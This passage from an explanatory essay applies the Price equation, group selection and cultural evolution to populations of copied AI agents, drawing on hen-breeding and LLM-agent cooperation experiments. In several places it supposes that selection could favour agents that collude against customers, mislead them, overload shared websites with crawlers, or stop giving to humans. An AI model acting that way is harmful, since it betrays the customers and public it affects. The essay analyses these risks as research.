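| Benefit goes to outsiders | 8 and 2 | 1 − 0.5z | −0.045 | −0.08 | 33.3% |

When both teams have five cooperators, the teams grow equally fast, so only competition within the teams changes the cooperators' share. That share falls, although cooperators do exactly as much good as before. It would still fall if the teams differed moderately, to 47.4 per cent with seven cooperators in one team and three in the other.

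In the last row, the cooperators help someone outside both teams, such as the public, and still lose fitness by doing so. The more cooperative team now has an average fitness of 0.6, against 0.9 for the other, so selection between the teams also disfavours cooperators. Selection between groups favours whatever makes a group grow, which may not help humans. It would favour agents that help humans only if humans rewarded their teams enough, for example by giving those teams more work.

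Competition between groups can even favour harmful agents. If sellers copied the pricing agents of the most profitable groups, the numbers in the first row could equally describe the spread of agents that collude against customers.

The equation covers a single round, and a rise in cooperation in one round may not last. If the teams that started with 8 and 2 cooperators stay separate and follow the same fitness rule, the overall share of cooperators peaks at 57.8 per cent after three rounds and falls below half by the sixth. By then, the faster-growing team makes up almost the whole population, and the cooperators' share of that team is shrinking. For cooperation to last, something must keep re-creating differences between groups, as imitation does in some models of cultural group selection.

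Imperfect copying could also reverse the result. Suppose one in ten copies of a cooperator does not cooperate. In the first row, this adds a transmission term of −0.093, which outweighs the total selection of +0.055, and the share of cooperators falls to 47.8 per cent. An error rate of about 6 per cent would cancel the gain.

### Selecting hens by the cage

Animal breeders have tested whether selecting whole groups changes how their members treat each other. A breeder who picks the individual hens that lay the most eggs may be picking hens that do well at their cage mates' expense. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead selected or rejected whole cages of White Leghorn hens, starting in 1982. Each cage housed the daughters of one father, and the families of the best-performing cages supplied the next generation.

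| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Survival time doubled, while the laying rate of living hens rose by about 30 per cent, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Muir also kept some unselected hens alone in cages, and 9.1 per cent of these died in the final year, so the selected hens were as safe with cage mates as the unselected hens were alone. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim these hens' beaks, which they do to limit injuries from pecking.

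Muir accepted or rejected whole cages, which removed most of the advantage a hen could gain by outdoing its cage mates. This brought the within-group term of the Price equation close to zero. Gardner (2015) shows in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that natural selection reliably raises group fitness only if there is almost no selection within groups. Otherwise it may favour traits that make groups less successful.

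The experiment is less conclusive about how much of the improvement came from selecting by cage. Its comparison flock lived in single cages, so we don't know how unselected hens would have fared together in the same years. Most of the improvement in survival had appeared by the third generation, and better conditions might have contributed. The experiment also had no matching line of hens selected individually.

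*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a study of Japanese quail that comes closer to this comparison. Researchers selected two lines for body weight over 23 rounds. In the first line they considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, while in the second they also counted its effect on the birds around it. Birds in the second line gained 0.52 ± 0.25 grams per round. The first line did not get heavier, and its deaths rose by 0.32 ± 0.15 per round. Selecting birds for their own growth had evidently also selected birds that limited the growth of others.

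Group selection can also work when the groups aren't families. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, Wade raised and lowered the population size of flour beetles by selecting among randomly formed groups, while selecting individuals had no effect. Goodnight found the same contrast for leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant.

*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* lists the conditions under which group selection works best: groups are small, consist of close relatives and seldom exchange members, and no member of a failed group breeds in another. These conditions rarely occur in nature, but a breeder can impose them. An operator of AI agents could easily do the same by building each team from copies of one model and deleting unsuccessful teams entirely. But the operator would get teams that excel at whatever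 gets them copied. Muir's hens became less dangerous to each other because deaths reduced a group's egg production. A team of sales agents selected by revenue might become better at working together and also at misleading customers.

### Whether an identity can explain anything

The derivation uses only definitions and algebra, so the equation holds for every population, whatever caused it to change. Van Veelen and colleagues therefore compared it in 2012 to a footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. Similarly, the equation gives biologists a general definition of selection. He agrees that predicting a particular population's future requires a model with further assumptions.

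They disagree about what the terms mean without such a model. Van Veelen (2020) argues in *The problem with the price equation* that the equation achieves its generality by making its terms meaningless. *The Generalized Price Equation* (Van Veelen 2024) gives a minimal example in which one parent carries a gene and has two offspring, while the other lacks it and has none. The equation correctly gives the rise in the gene's share, from one half to 1. But two parents are far too few to show that the gene caused the difference in offspring, which may have been luck.

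More data doesn't solve the problem if we assume the wrong model. In the two-team example, suppose cooperation helps only when at least 8 of the 10 members cooperate. Members of such a team have a fitness of 2.6, members of any other team have 1.4, and cooperators still lose 0.5 from that. With 8 and 2 cooperators, the fitness values and all the terms of the Price equation are the same as in the original example. But if the teams instead have 7 and 3 cooperators, the share of cooperators afterwards is 39.1 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent under the original rule. The equation correctly describes either outcome after it has happened, but someone who had observed only the first pair of teams could not have used it to predict which to expect.

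Van Veelen proposes a family of similar equations, one for each statistical model of how fitness depends on the trait. All of them are identities, so a researcher must choose among them as a statistician would, by asking which model fits the data. The familiar version in terms of regression belongs to the simplest model, where fitness rises or falls in a straight line. Gardner disputes that the original equation assumes a straight line at all. It writes the covariance as

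Cov(w, z) = β Var(z),

where β is the slope of the best-fitting line and Var(z) is the variance of the trait. This product is exact however badly the line fits. That is enough to measure the selection that occurred, but the threshold example shows why the slope is a poor guide to what would happen in a different population.

Price had doubts too. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he wrote to Hamilton in August 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. The first two rows of the two-team table show the problem. Both use the same fitness rule, but total selection is +0.055 when cooperators are mostly together and −0.125 when they are evenly spread. Someone who knew only these totals could not tell whether the difference came from the fitness rule or from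 how cooperators were distributed between the teams.

### When groups differ but do nothing

The between-group term is also easy to misread as evidence that groups matter. When the benefit goes to outsiders, an agent's fitness depends only on its own trait, not on its team. The between-group term is still −0.045, because the team with more cooperators has more agents that lose fitness by cooperating. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* warns that the Price method can mistake such a by-product of individual selection for selection between groups. The study therefore used contextual analysis of aggressive mating to test whether the average aggression of the males around a male helped to explain his success, after accounting for his own aggression.

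In the two-team example, contextual analysis fits the formula

w = a + b₁z + b₂x,

where a is a constant, b₁ is the effect of an agent's own trait and b₂ is the effect of its team's share of cooperators. Total selection then divides into an individual part, b₁Var(z), and a group part, b₂Var(x). With half of the agents cooperating, Var(z) is 0.25. With 8 and 2 cooperators in the teams, Var(x) is 0.09.

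The two methods always give the same total selection, but they can divide it very differently. The table adds two situations. In the first, each team has a fixed number of places, so w = 1 + 0.5x − 0.5z and both teams have an average fitness of 1. In the second, the trait has no effect, but the team with 8 cooperators belongs to a richer company that makes two copies of every agent, while the other team's company makes one.

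| Situation, with 8 and 2 cooperators | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group part | Contextual: individual part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit stays in the team | +0.135 | −0.08 | +0.18 | −0.125 |
| Benefit goes to outsiders | −0.045 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Fixed number of places | 0 | −0.08 | +0.045 | −0.125 |
| Trait does nothing, one company is richer | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |

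Contextual analysis gives the more sensible answer when the benefit goes to outsiders, because it finds no group effect. When the number of places is fixed, it finds a group effect because an agent does better with more cooperative teammates, even though neither team grows faster than the other. Gardner therefore argues that contextual analysis does not measure group selection in the traditional sense, since its unit is still the individual agent.

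Both methods fail when one company is richer. The cooperators' share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and both methods attribute the rise to the group's share of cooperators, although the company's extra money caused all of it. Gardner's 2015 paper covers the same problem in animals, where a useless or slightly harmful gene can spread because its carriers happen to live in good conditions. Gardner proposes measuring selection separately among individuals in similar circumstances, which here would mean comparing only companies with similar budgets.

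Choosing between the methods therefore requires knowing something about causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* makes this point about the Price equation, citing work by the philosophers Okasha and Jeler. The algebra can't show whether the between-group term in a given population correctly represents selection on groups or whether differences between individuals produce part of it. In the second case, contextual analysis may be the better choice.

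### Group selection or kin selection

Biologists have another way to explain costly cooperation. According to the theory of kin selection, helping can spread if it benefits relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule states that a trait spreads if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit and r measures how closely the helper's trait predicts the traits of those it interacts with.

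The rule works in the two-team example, where b is 2 and c is 0.5. For teams with 8 and 2 cooperators, r is Var(x)/Var(z) = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Then rb is 0.72, which is more than 0.5, so cooperators spread. With 7 and 3 cooperators, r is 0.16 and rb is 0.32, so they decline. When cooperators are evenly divided between the teams, r is zero. We can therefore predict whether cooperators will spread without mentioning selection between groups.

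Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of the same process, and that decades of argument between their supporters had little substance. Most biologists share this view, according to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, but a growing number dissent. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* presents a simple model in which the equivalence fails. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen traces the failure to cases where cooperation is beneficial only if enough others cooperate. Researchers can still calculate values of b and c afterwards that make Hamilton's rule hold, but those values no longer describe what a cooperator gives others and what it gives up.

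In the threshold version of the example, the benefit again appears to be 2 when the teams have 8 and 2 cooperators. When they have 7 and 3, no team reaches the threshold and the benefit falls to zero, so no fixed value of b describes both cases.

It is also less clear who counts as kin when the trait is an idea or a habit. Van Veelen suggests that people who inherited an idea from the same source could count, but not people who seek each other out because they already agree. Copies of one AI agent would easily count as kin by this test. But the distinction matters little to an operator who wants cooperation to spread, because either way cooperators must meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance.

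### What one would have to measure in AI agents

To apply the equation to AI agents, researchers would need a trait, a copying rate, a division into groups and a record of how the trait changes when agents are copied. Many experiments with language models lack at least one of these. GovSim's fishery simulations, for example, record every agent's catch, but nobody copies the successful agents, so there is no fitness to measure.

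The trait should be a number measured the same way for every agent, such as the share of a resource the agent leaves for others or how often it reports its own mistakes. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) instead uses performance as the trait in a version of the equation for companies that employ both people and AI agents. This would show whether a company's workforce was getting better at its job, but the workforce could improve while treating outsiders worse.

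Harré gives people and AI agents separate within-group terms, because different pressures may act on each. He also adds terms that pair the fitness of one kind of worker with the performance of the other. This second set of terms needs its own justification, since Price's derivation pairs each individual's fitness only with that individual's own trait.

Researchers counting copies of AI agents would have to follow them long enough to see which ones leave successors. A company might start a thousand copies of one agent for an afternoon's work and then delete them all, while keeping a single copy of another as the basis for next year's product. Gardner's 2015 paper makes a comparable point about cancer. Cancer cells multiply inside an animal but usually leave no descendants after it dies, so Gardner does not count their spread as natural selection in the strict sense.

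They would also have to decide how to count agents that imitate others but are not copied themselves. They could count each agent as the offspring of the agent its current behaviour came from. Changes from an agent's own learning belong in the transmission term. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that the same equation can also describe the learning process itself, with a model's adjustable parameters as the traits.

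The groups should consist of agents that affect each other's success, which could be a company, a team or all the agents that use one message board. The choice changes how much selection appears between groups and how much within them. In the two-team example, when the benefit goes to outsiders, total selection is −0.125 however we group the 20 agents. The part between groups is −0.045 if the groups have 8 and 2 cooperators, and zero if they have 5 each.

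To measure transmission, researchers would have to give the same test to an agent and its copies. An operator may edit a copy's instructions, retrain it or run it on a newer model, and any of these could change its conduct. An update to a model that many companies use could change all their agents at once. This would appear as a large transmission term in the Price equation, and it could outweigh all the change that selection had produced.

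Simulations show that such records are feasible. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* tracked an artificial population whose members formed colonies, and calculated selection within colonies, selection among colonies, and transmission over time. Altruists generally appeared to decline as a share of their own colonies, so selection among colonies had to offset that decline.

In real companies, interpreting the numbers would be harder than collecting them. A comparison of two companies gives only two points for the between-group term, and one company may have more money. An operator with many teams could avoid both problems by giving the teams equal budgets and randomly assigning the number of cooperators on each. If the teams with more cooperators still earned more copies, the operator would have good evidence that the cooperators caused the difference.

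## Cultural group selection and the imitation of successful agents

In the two-team example, cooperation rose for only three rounds before it declined. It would last longer if something kept each team uniform and the teams different. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of culture, proposed that culture does this in human groups. According to their theory of cultural group selection, norms spread because groups that hold them do better, attract members or are imitated. They developed the theory to explain why people cooperate in large groups of strangers, but it may also apply to AI agents whose operators copy whatever earns the most.

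### Why culture can keep groups different

Migration erases genetic differences between groups. If newcomers from the wider population make up a tenth of each group in every generation, the difference between two groups halves in about seven generations. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, considers genetic group selection unlikely to have played a major role in human evolution because people migrate so much. According to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, group selection can also favour helping that lowers the helper's fitness by more than 10 per cent only if groups have around five members.

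Newcomers can't change their genes, but they can adopt local habits. One way is conformist learning, which means adopting the majority's behaviour more often than its share of the group alone would suggest. Boyd and Richerson describe it with the formula

x′ = x + Dx(1 − x)(2x − 1),

where x is the share of the group with a certain habit, x′ is the share after a round of learning, and D is the strength of conformity. With D = 0.5, a habit that 60 per cent of the group share rises to 62.4 per cent. Now suppose that everyone in a group has the habit, and that in each round newcomers without it take the place of 5 per cent of the members. The habit's share settles at about 89 per cent. Without conformity, the habit would eventually disappear.

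Conformity works less well if people everywhere lean towards the same behaviour. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation*, added such a shared leaning to a model in which people conform and also copy those who do well. A group's average behaviour then settles at

u* = (N u_f/v_f + u_p/v_p) / (N/v_f + 1/v_p).

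u_f is the behaviour that works best in the group's surroundings, u_p is the behaviour everyone leans towards, and N is the number of people each learner observes. A larger v_f means that departing from the best behaviour does less harm, and a larger v_p means that the shared leaning is weaker. The formula does not include the group's original behaviour, so two groups in the same surroundings end up behaving alike whatever their history.

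Groups can keep arbitrary differences if they reward members who follow local norms or punish those who break them. Members who follow the norm then get higher payoffs, so payoff-biased imitation, or copying those with higher payoffs, keeps the norm in place. Manning and colleagues found that such reinforcement readily preserved differences that the shared leaning would otherwise have erased.

The finding matters for AI agents because copies of one model share its biases. In the naming game, large groups built on the same model usually settled on the same word even though the groups had no contact with each other. So conformity alone would probably leave few differences between such groups for selection to act on.

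### Selection among stable norms

A population is evolutionarily stable if it drives out any rare new type. In *Group Selection Among Alternative Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (1990), Boyd and Richerson studied groups that had settled on different stable behaviours. This stability makes selection between groups easier because it preserves the differences between them, as the stag hunt shows. If hare hunters arrive and make up a tenth of a group that hunts stag, hunting stag brings 3.6 on average and hunting hare brings 3, so the newcomers do better by switching. Stag hunters who join a group that hunts hare also do better by switching. Both groups therefore restore their own convention after each wave of migration. In a social dilemma, by contrast, selection between groups has to keep making up for the cooperators that each group loses.

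Boyd and Richerson showed that the better convention could spread even if groups were large, migration was substantial and a failed group's members merely scattered. For this to happen, learning within groups had to be fast compared with migration, and a new group had to draw enough of its founders from a single successful group (more than three-quarters in the stag hunt).

The stag hunt has two stable conventions, whereas in a one-round public goods game the only stable outcome is that nobody contributes. Boyd and Richerson's 1992 article showed how punishment can make other outcomes stable. If a member gains more from the others' cooperation than it loses by coercing them all, punishers can establish themselves in the group. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), however, they never exceed a modest share of it, because members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, known as second-order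 free-riders, avoid that loss.

The other possibility is a "moralistic" strategy, whose followers obey the norm, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. In simplified form, let c be the cost of obeying, K the cost of punishing an offender, and P the penalty for failing to do either. If everyone follows the strategy, no one gains by abandoning it as long as

P > c and P > K.

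Neither condition requires the norm to benefit the group. A norm that everyone must burn a tenth of their income could be as stable as one that they must pay it into a common fund. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment can stabilise. In the theory, it is competition between groups that favours useful norms over harmful ones. Groups can compete without war, since people can copy a prestigious group or move to it.

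### A model of punishment and group conflict

The moralistic strategy requires people to punish those who don't punish. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson dropped this requirement in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003) to see whether conflict between groups could sustain cooperation without it. Their simulated population had 128 groups and three types of people. Contributors cooperate, defectors don't, and punishers cooperate and also punish. One group started with only punishers and the others with only defectors. Each simulated year had five steps:

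1. Contributors and punishers cooperate, at a cost of 0.2 each. They fail to do so by mistake 2 per cent of the time.
2. Punishers penalise everyone in their group who did not cooperate. A defector surrounded by punishers loses 0.8, and a punisher surrounded by defectors spends 0.2.
3. Each person compares payoffs with someone else, who belongs to the same group 99 per cent of the time. Person i copies person j with probability Wⱼ/(Wᵢ + Wⱼ), where W is a person's payoff. Someone who earned 0.8, for example, copies someone who earned 1 about 56 per cent of the time.
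4. The groups pair off at random, and 1.5 per cent of the pairs fight. Group i defeats group j with probability ½(1 + dⱼ − dᵢ), where d is a group's share of defectors. The winner replaces the loser.
5. One person in a hundred switches type at random.

Let x be the share of contributors in a group and y the share of punishers. Leaving aside mistakes and anything that all members share equally, their payoffs are:

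| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contributor | −0.2 |
| Defector | −0.8y |
| Punisher | −0.2 − 0.2(1 − x − y) |

Once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group, defectors earn less than contributors. Contributors earn more than punishers whenever there are defectors to punish, but the difference shrinks from 0.2 when almost everyone defects to 0.006 when 3 per cent do. Without punishment, a contributor earns 0.2 less than a defector however many others cooperate. Conflict between groups can therefore protect punishers much more easily than contributors in groups without punishers.

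Without punishment, cooperation remained common only in very small groups, of roughly ten members or fewer. With punishment, it survived in groups of several dozen. More frequent conflict allowed it to survive in larger groups, while more mixing between groups limited it to smaller ones. Punishment also stopped helping if punishers' payoffs fell by a fixed amount even when there was no one to punish, as they would in a group that must maintain a permanent police force.

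In a 2010 model, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles let punishers signal their willingness to punish and act only if enough others joined in. Each punisher therefore lost less by punishing, and punishment could spread even if it was rare at first.

### The evidence from human groups

The conflict rate in the 2003 model came from Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), who used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups disappeared. The rates ranged from about 2 to 31 per cent per generation, and the survivors of a defeated group often joined other groups. The researchers estimated that, at these rates, a norm that benefits groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

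The 2003 model gives a similar figure. If cooperative groups always defeat uncooperative ones, their share of all groups, q, grows at the rate

dq/dt = 0.015q(1 − q).

Going from 1 to 99 per cent then takes 2 ln(99)/0.015, or about 613 years, so conquest is too slow to explain changes that take decades. Imitation could be faster, because a group can adopt a neighbour's norm without being destroyed. Boyd and Richerson modelled this process in 2002.

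Selection between groups also requires the groups to differ. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries using survey answers about values and beliefs. On average, about 8 per cent of the cultural variation lay between the countries, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the genetic variation. If we use these shares as r in Hamilton's rule, the benefit of a cultural trait must be more than 12.5 times its cost, and that of a genetic trait more than 200 times. Culture therefore gives group selection more scope, but group selection did not necessarily produce the differences, since laws, schools and history also make countries differ.

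Hamilton's rule also assumes that groups compete with the whole population. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* cites work by Akdeniz and van Veelen, who found that cooperation is harder to sustain when groups compete mostly with their neighbours. A cooperative group's neighbours are often cooperative too, which reduces its advantage.

In a laboratory study, *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found that people punished defectors in their own group more, but not cooperators, when their group was competing with another. This fits the theory, although people might also have reasoned that a group in a contest needs everyone's contribution.

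Richerson and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that cultural group selection is essential for explaining human cooperation. But they could not say how much it had contributed compared with other processes, many of which could have operated at the same time.

### Objections to the theory

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the comparison with natural selection in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Genes copy themselves accurately, and their mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. A successful society usually grows or gains power instead of producing copies of itself, and people invent institutions for a purpose. Pinker also argued that much apparent sacrifice for the group comes from self-interest or coercion, as when an army punishes deserters.

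Smith accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people adopt whatever norms their group has. People often judge norms and reshape them to suit their own interests. Since people usually do better when their group does, this reshaping can also produce norms that benefit the group. The usefulness of a group's norms is therefore weak evidence that they arose through selection among groups with arbitrary norms.

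Other critics question whether punishment needs group selection to evolve. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated agents that belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishers did not have to penalise every free-rider they met, and free-riders could respond to punishment by cooperating in future. Under these assumptions, punishment could benefit the punisher, and it evolved by individual selection even in fairly large groups.

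Part of Pinker's objection is weaker for AI agents, because an operator can copy an entire team exactly. But operators also design teams, so a helpful norm among agents could come from a designer's foresight, selection or both.

### Language models that copy what succeeds

An early experiment with language models found that cooperation could persist when agents in a single group copied its successful members. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a donor game in which an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. Each generation had 12 agents. The six that finished with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Agents could see how a potential recipient had treated others.

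Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous, GPT-4o groups did not, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups fell in between. The Claude groups also did better when agents could spend resources to punish others, but the other two did not. These models are now old, and results varied from run to run. No groups competed with each other, so cooperation must have survived because agents could treat generous partners better than stingy ones.

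Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, removed this protection. Their agents were anonymous and could not communicate, and each saw only how many others had cooperated in previous rounds. The researchers used three repeated games of 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, contributions double and all players share the result.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the players contribute, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1.
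- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows. A greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one. The stock survives in the long run only if more than two-thirds of the players hold back.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for every game, 9,216 in all. The instructions used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" for the first kind and "opportunistic" for the second. The model first described its strategy in plain language, then turned the description into a program. The programs could then play without further calls to the model, which made large groups affordable. Developers could also inspect a strategy before using it.

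Both kinds of agent can be individually aligned in the sense of doing what the user asked, but selfish instructions could produce a group that never starts to cooperate. A typical Selfish strategy from GPT defected in the first round of the public goods game and, after two consecutive rounds with too little cooperation, refused to contribute for the rest of the game. If every player used this strategy, each would wait for the others to contribute first.

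Next, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one model and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in randomly formed groups. The user then compared results with one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))).

Here π is a user's total payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is the strength of selection. With the standard setting of β = 1, users copied someone equally successful half the time, and someone who had done better by 0.1 about 52.5 per cent of the time. Users who copied someone received a new strategy written by that person's model with the same attitude, rather than that person's exact strategy. Models and attitudes also changed at random, each with a probability of 0.25 per cent per generation.

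The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100 per cent at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
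| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The 23 per cent in the collective risk game is no better than failure, since a group of 64 would score about 24 per cent if no one ever contributed. That score is above zero because the worst result occurs when 31 players contribute and miss the target of 32.

### Why small groups did better

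Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped the Collective users in groups of 4. Small random groups differ more from one another than large ones do. Differences between groups account for about a quarter of the variation in attitude when groups have 4 users, but less than 2 per cent when they have 64. If half of the users are Collective, on average one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of Collective users, and these groups may earn enough to spread their attitude. Groups of 64 are almost never entirely Collective, and about three-quarters of them have between 28 and 36 Collective users.

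This variation alone would not be enough. In a public goods game with 4 players, a contributor gets back only half of what it contributes, so an agent that always contributes still loses to one that never does. Smith calls this strong altruism, because helpers would do better by not helping. It can spread only if helpers meet each other more often than they would by chance. Weak altruism, in which helpers gain by helping but others in their group gain more, can spread even in randomly formed groups.

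Repeated play may have turned the first kind of altruism into the second, an explanation that doesn't require competition between groups. Many of the strategies contribute if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of 4, each agent is one of only three opponents that the others observe, so its contribution can lead them to contribute too, and it can then gain back what it gave up. In a group of 64, it is one of 63 and has little influence.

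Two further tests fit this explanation better than one based on lucky groupings. When users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, luck with partners should have mattered less, but the results hardly changed. Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection, with these results for groups of 4:

| Game | Measure | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collective users | 53% | 40% | 18% |
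| Public goods | Welfare | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Collective risk | Collective users | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Collective risk | Welfare | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Common resource | Collective users | 61% | 56% | 12% |
| Common resource | Welfare | 83% | 91% | 94% |

In the public goods game, the Collective attitude became much rarer when users copied high earners more reliably, which suggests that selection did not favour it overall. Without selection, random changes would keep both attitudes at about 50 per cent, so some of the Collective users at the weaker selection settings probably survived because selection had little effect.

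In the common resource game, Collective users nearly disappeared under strong selection, but welfare rose. Gemini users with the Selfish attitude made up 87 per cent of the population, and in groups of 4 even their strategies sustained the resource. The good outcome therefore depended more on how one model interpreted "selfish" than on the survival of well-intentioned users.

The result also depended on group size. In groups of 64, even those with only Gemini's Collective strategies reached just 50 per cent of the possible range in this game. A developer who had tested Gemini only in groups of 4 would have missed this.

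Larger groups did badly in all three games at every strength of selection. Users in the simulation chose models only by payoff, with no brand loyalty or switching costs, and the three models were small and used little reasoning. The exact percentages are therefore a poor forecast for real markets. The results show what can happen when users copy high earners and agents cannot identify, punish or exclude free-riders.

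### What would count as a group of deployed agents

The groups in this simulation lasted for one game, and users could copy anyone in the population. In the 2003 model of punishment, groups lasted for years and people mostly copied members of their own group. We can therefore infer little from Willis and colleagues' results about what would happen if groups of agents stayed together.

Lasting groups can make a large difference. Discover's *Cooperation and multilevel selection* explains a model by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak in which groups grow and occasionally split. Cooperation spreads if

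b/c > 1 + n/m,

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. For 512 agents, the benefit would have to exceed the cost by a factor of about 1.03 in 128 groups of 4, but by a factor of 9 in 8 groups of 64. Migration raises the requirement further.

It is hard to decide where one group of deployed agents ends and another begins. Richerson et al. (2003) count heritable variation at any level above the individual as a basis for group selection, so even all the users of one model could qualify as a group. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives a practical test, which requires that groups differ in their institutions or typical behaviour and that some of these institutions or behaviours spread between groups more than others. Groups can imitate a visible practice, such as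 putting a radio antenna on a boat, but a hidden one, such as good bookkeeping, may spread only because groups without it fail. Companies usually keep their agents' instructions private, so rivals may see that a team of agents succeeds without learning which of its norms to copy.

Agents that affect one another may also belong to different companies. Willis and colleagues give the example of many users' assistants sharing an online service that slows down when demand is too high. The assistants form a group in that the slowdown affects them all, but no one copies or replaces them together. Selection could favour the company with the most successful assistants without favouring assistants that limit their use of the service.

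Groups of agents may not stay different for long either, because many companies use the same models and receive the same updates. Workers who change jobs and suppliers who sell the same instructions to many clients would also make groups more alike. But an operator who copies a whole team easily meets Boyd and Richerson's condition that a new group's founders come from a single successful group. Replacement could also be fast. If the contests in the 2003 model took place daily instead of yearly, a cooperative norm could spread to almost all groups in 613 days.

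A related model, in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), simulated people who used AI either for advice on their work or to do most of it. Leaving the work to AI raised average results at first but made results less varied, and progress depended on a few learners doing unusually well. In one comparison, the populations that used AI for advice overtook the others after 18 generations. When people copied successful individuals from the whole population, leaving the work to AI still took over. Using AI for advice could prevail only if selection also acted between groups with strong boundaries.

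Even well-separated groups can overuse a resource that they all share. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) simulated agents that inherited harvesting habits and rules about access and monitoring. With local resources, groups that restrained themselves kept the benefit, and selection between groups outweighed the advantage of greedy individuals. With one global resource, selection favoured greed both within and between groups, and the resource always collapsed. AI companies' crawlers, which download web pages for training data, may be using a shared resource of this second kind. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that took some small code-hosting sites offline while competing for the sites' data. A company that slowed its crawlers would leave more capacity for its rivals, so competition would not reward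 it for holding back.

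## Whether alignment lasts when successful agents are copied

Selection works against agents that give resources to humans, both within and between groups, as in the Price equation example where the benefit went to outsiders. In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang counts such agents as aligned and asks whether they could keep giving to humans if they refused to trade with agents that don't give.

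### The farming game

Half of the agents in Chassang's model grow barley and half grow hops. Beer requires both crops, so no agent can produce anything useful alone. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent plants and harvests its crop.
2. Each barley farmer meets a random hops farmer. They read each other's principles and decide whether to trade. If both agree, both get beer.
3. Each agent divides its beer between humans and its own expansion.
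4. Some farms die. Existing farms win the vacant places in proportion to the beer they put into expansion, and each new farm inherits its parent's principles.

In the mathematical version, every harvest is worth 1. Let μ(x) be the share of the population that belongs to type x, and s(x) the share of its beer that type x gives to humans. Let τ(x, x′) be 1 if types x and x′ agree to trade and 0 if they don't. The fitness of type x is the beer it invests on average:

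f(x) = (1 − s(x)) Σ μ(x′) τ(x, x′)

With f̄ as the average fitness of the population, the share of each type changes according to the replicator equation:

dμ(x)/dt = μ(x) (f(x) − f̄) / f̄

A type spreads if it invests more than the average. Suppose altruists give half of their beer to humans and trade with everyone. A selfish agent finds as many partners, gives nothing and invests twice as much. If every farm changed hands every round, the ratio of selfish agents to altruists would double each time, and selfish farms would go from 1 in 100 to a majority in seven rounds.

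### Why chains of enforcement unravel

If all agents give half and refuse to trade with anyone who gives nothing, a selfish newcomer finds no partners and dies out. But when there are no selfish agents, an agent that gives half and trades with everyone does as well as the others. Such tolerant agents can become more common by chance, and once they make up more than half of the population, a selfish agent finds enough partners to outgrow the rest.

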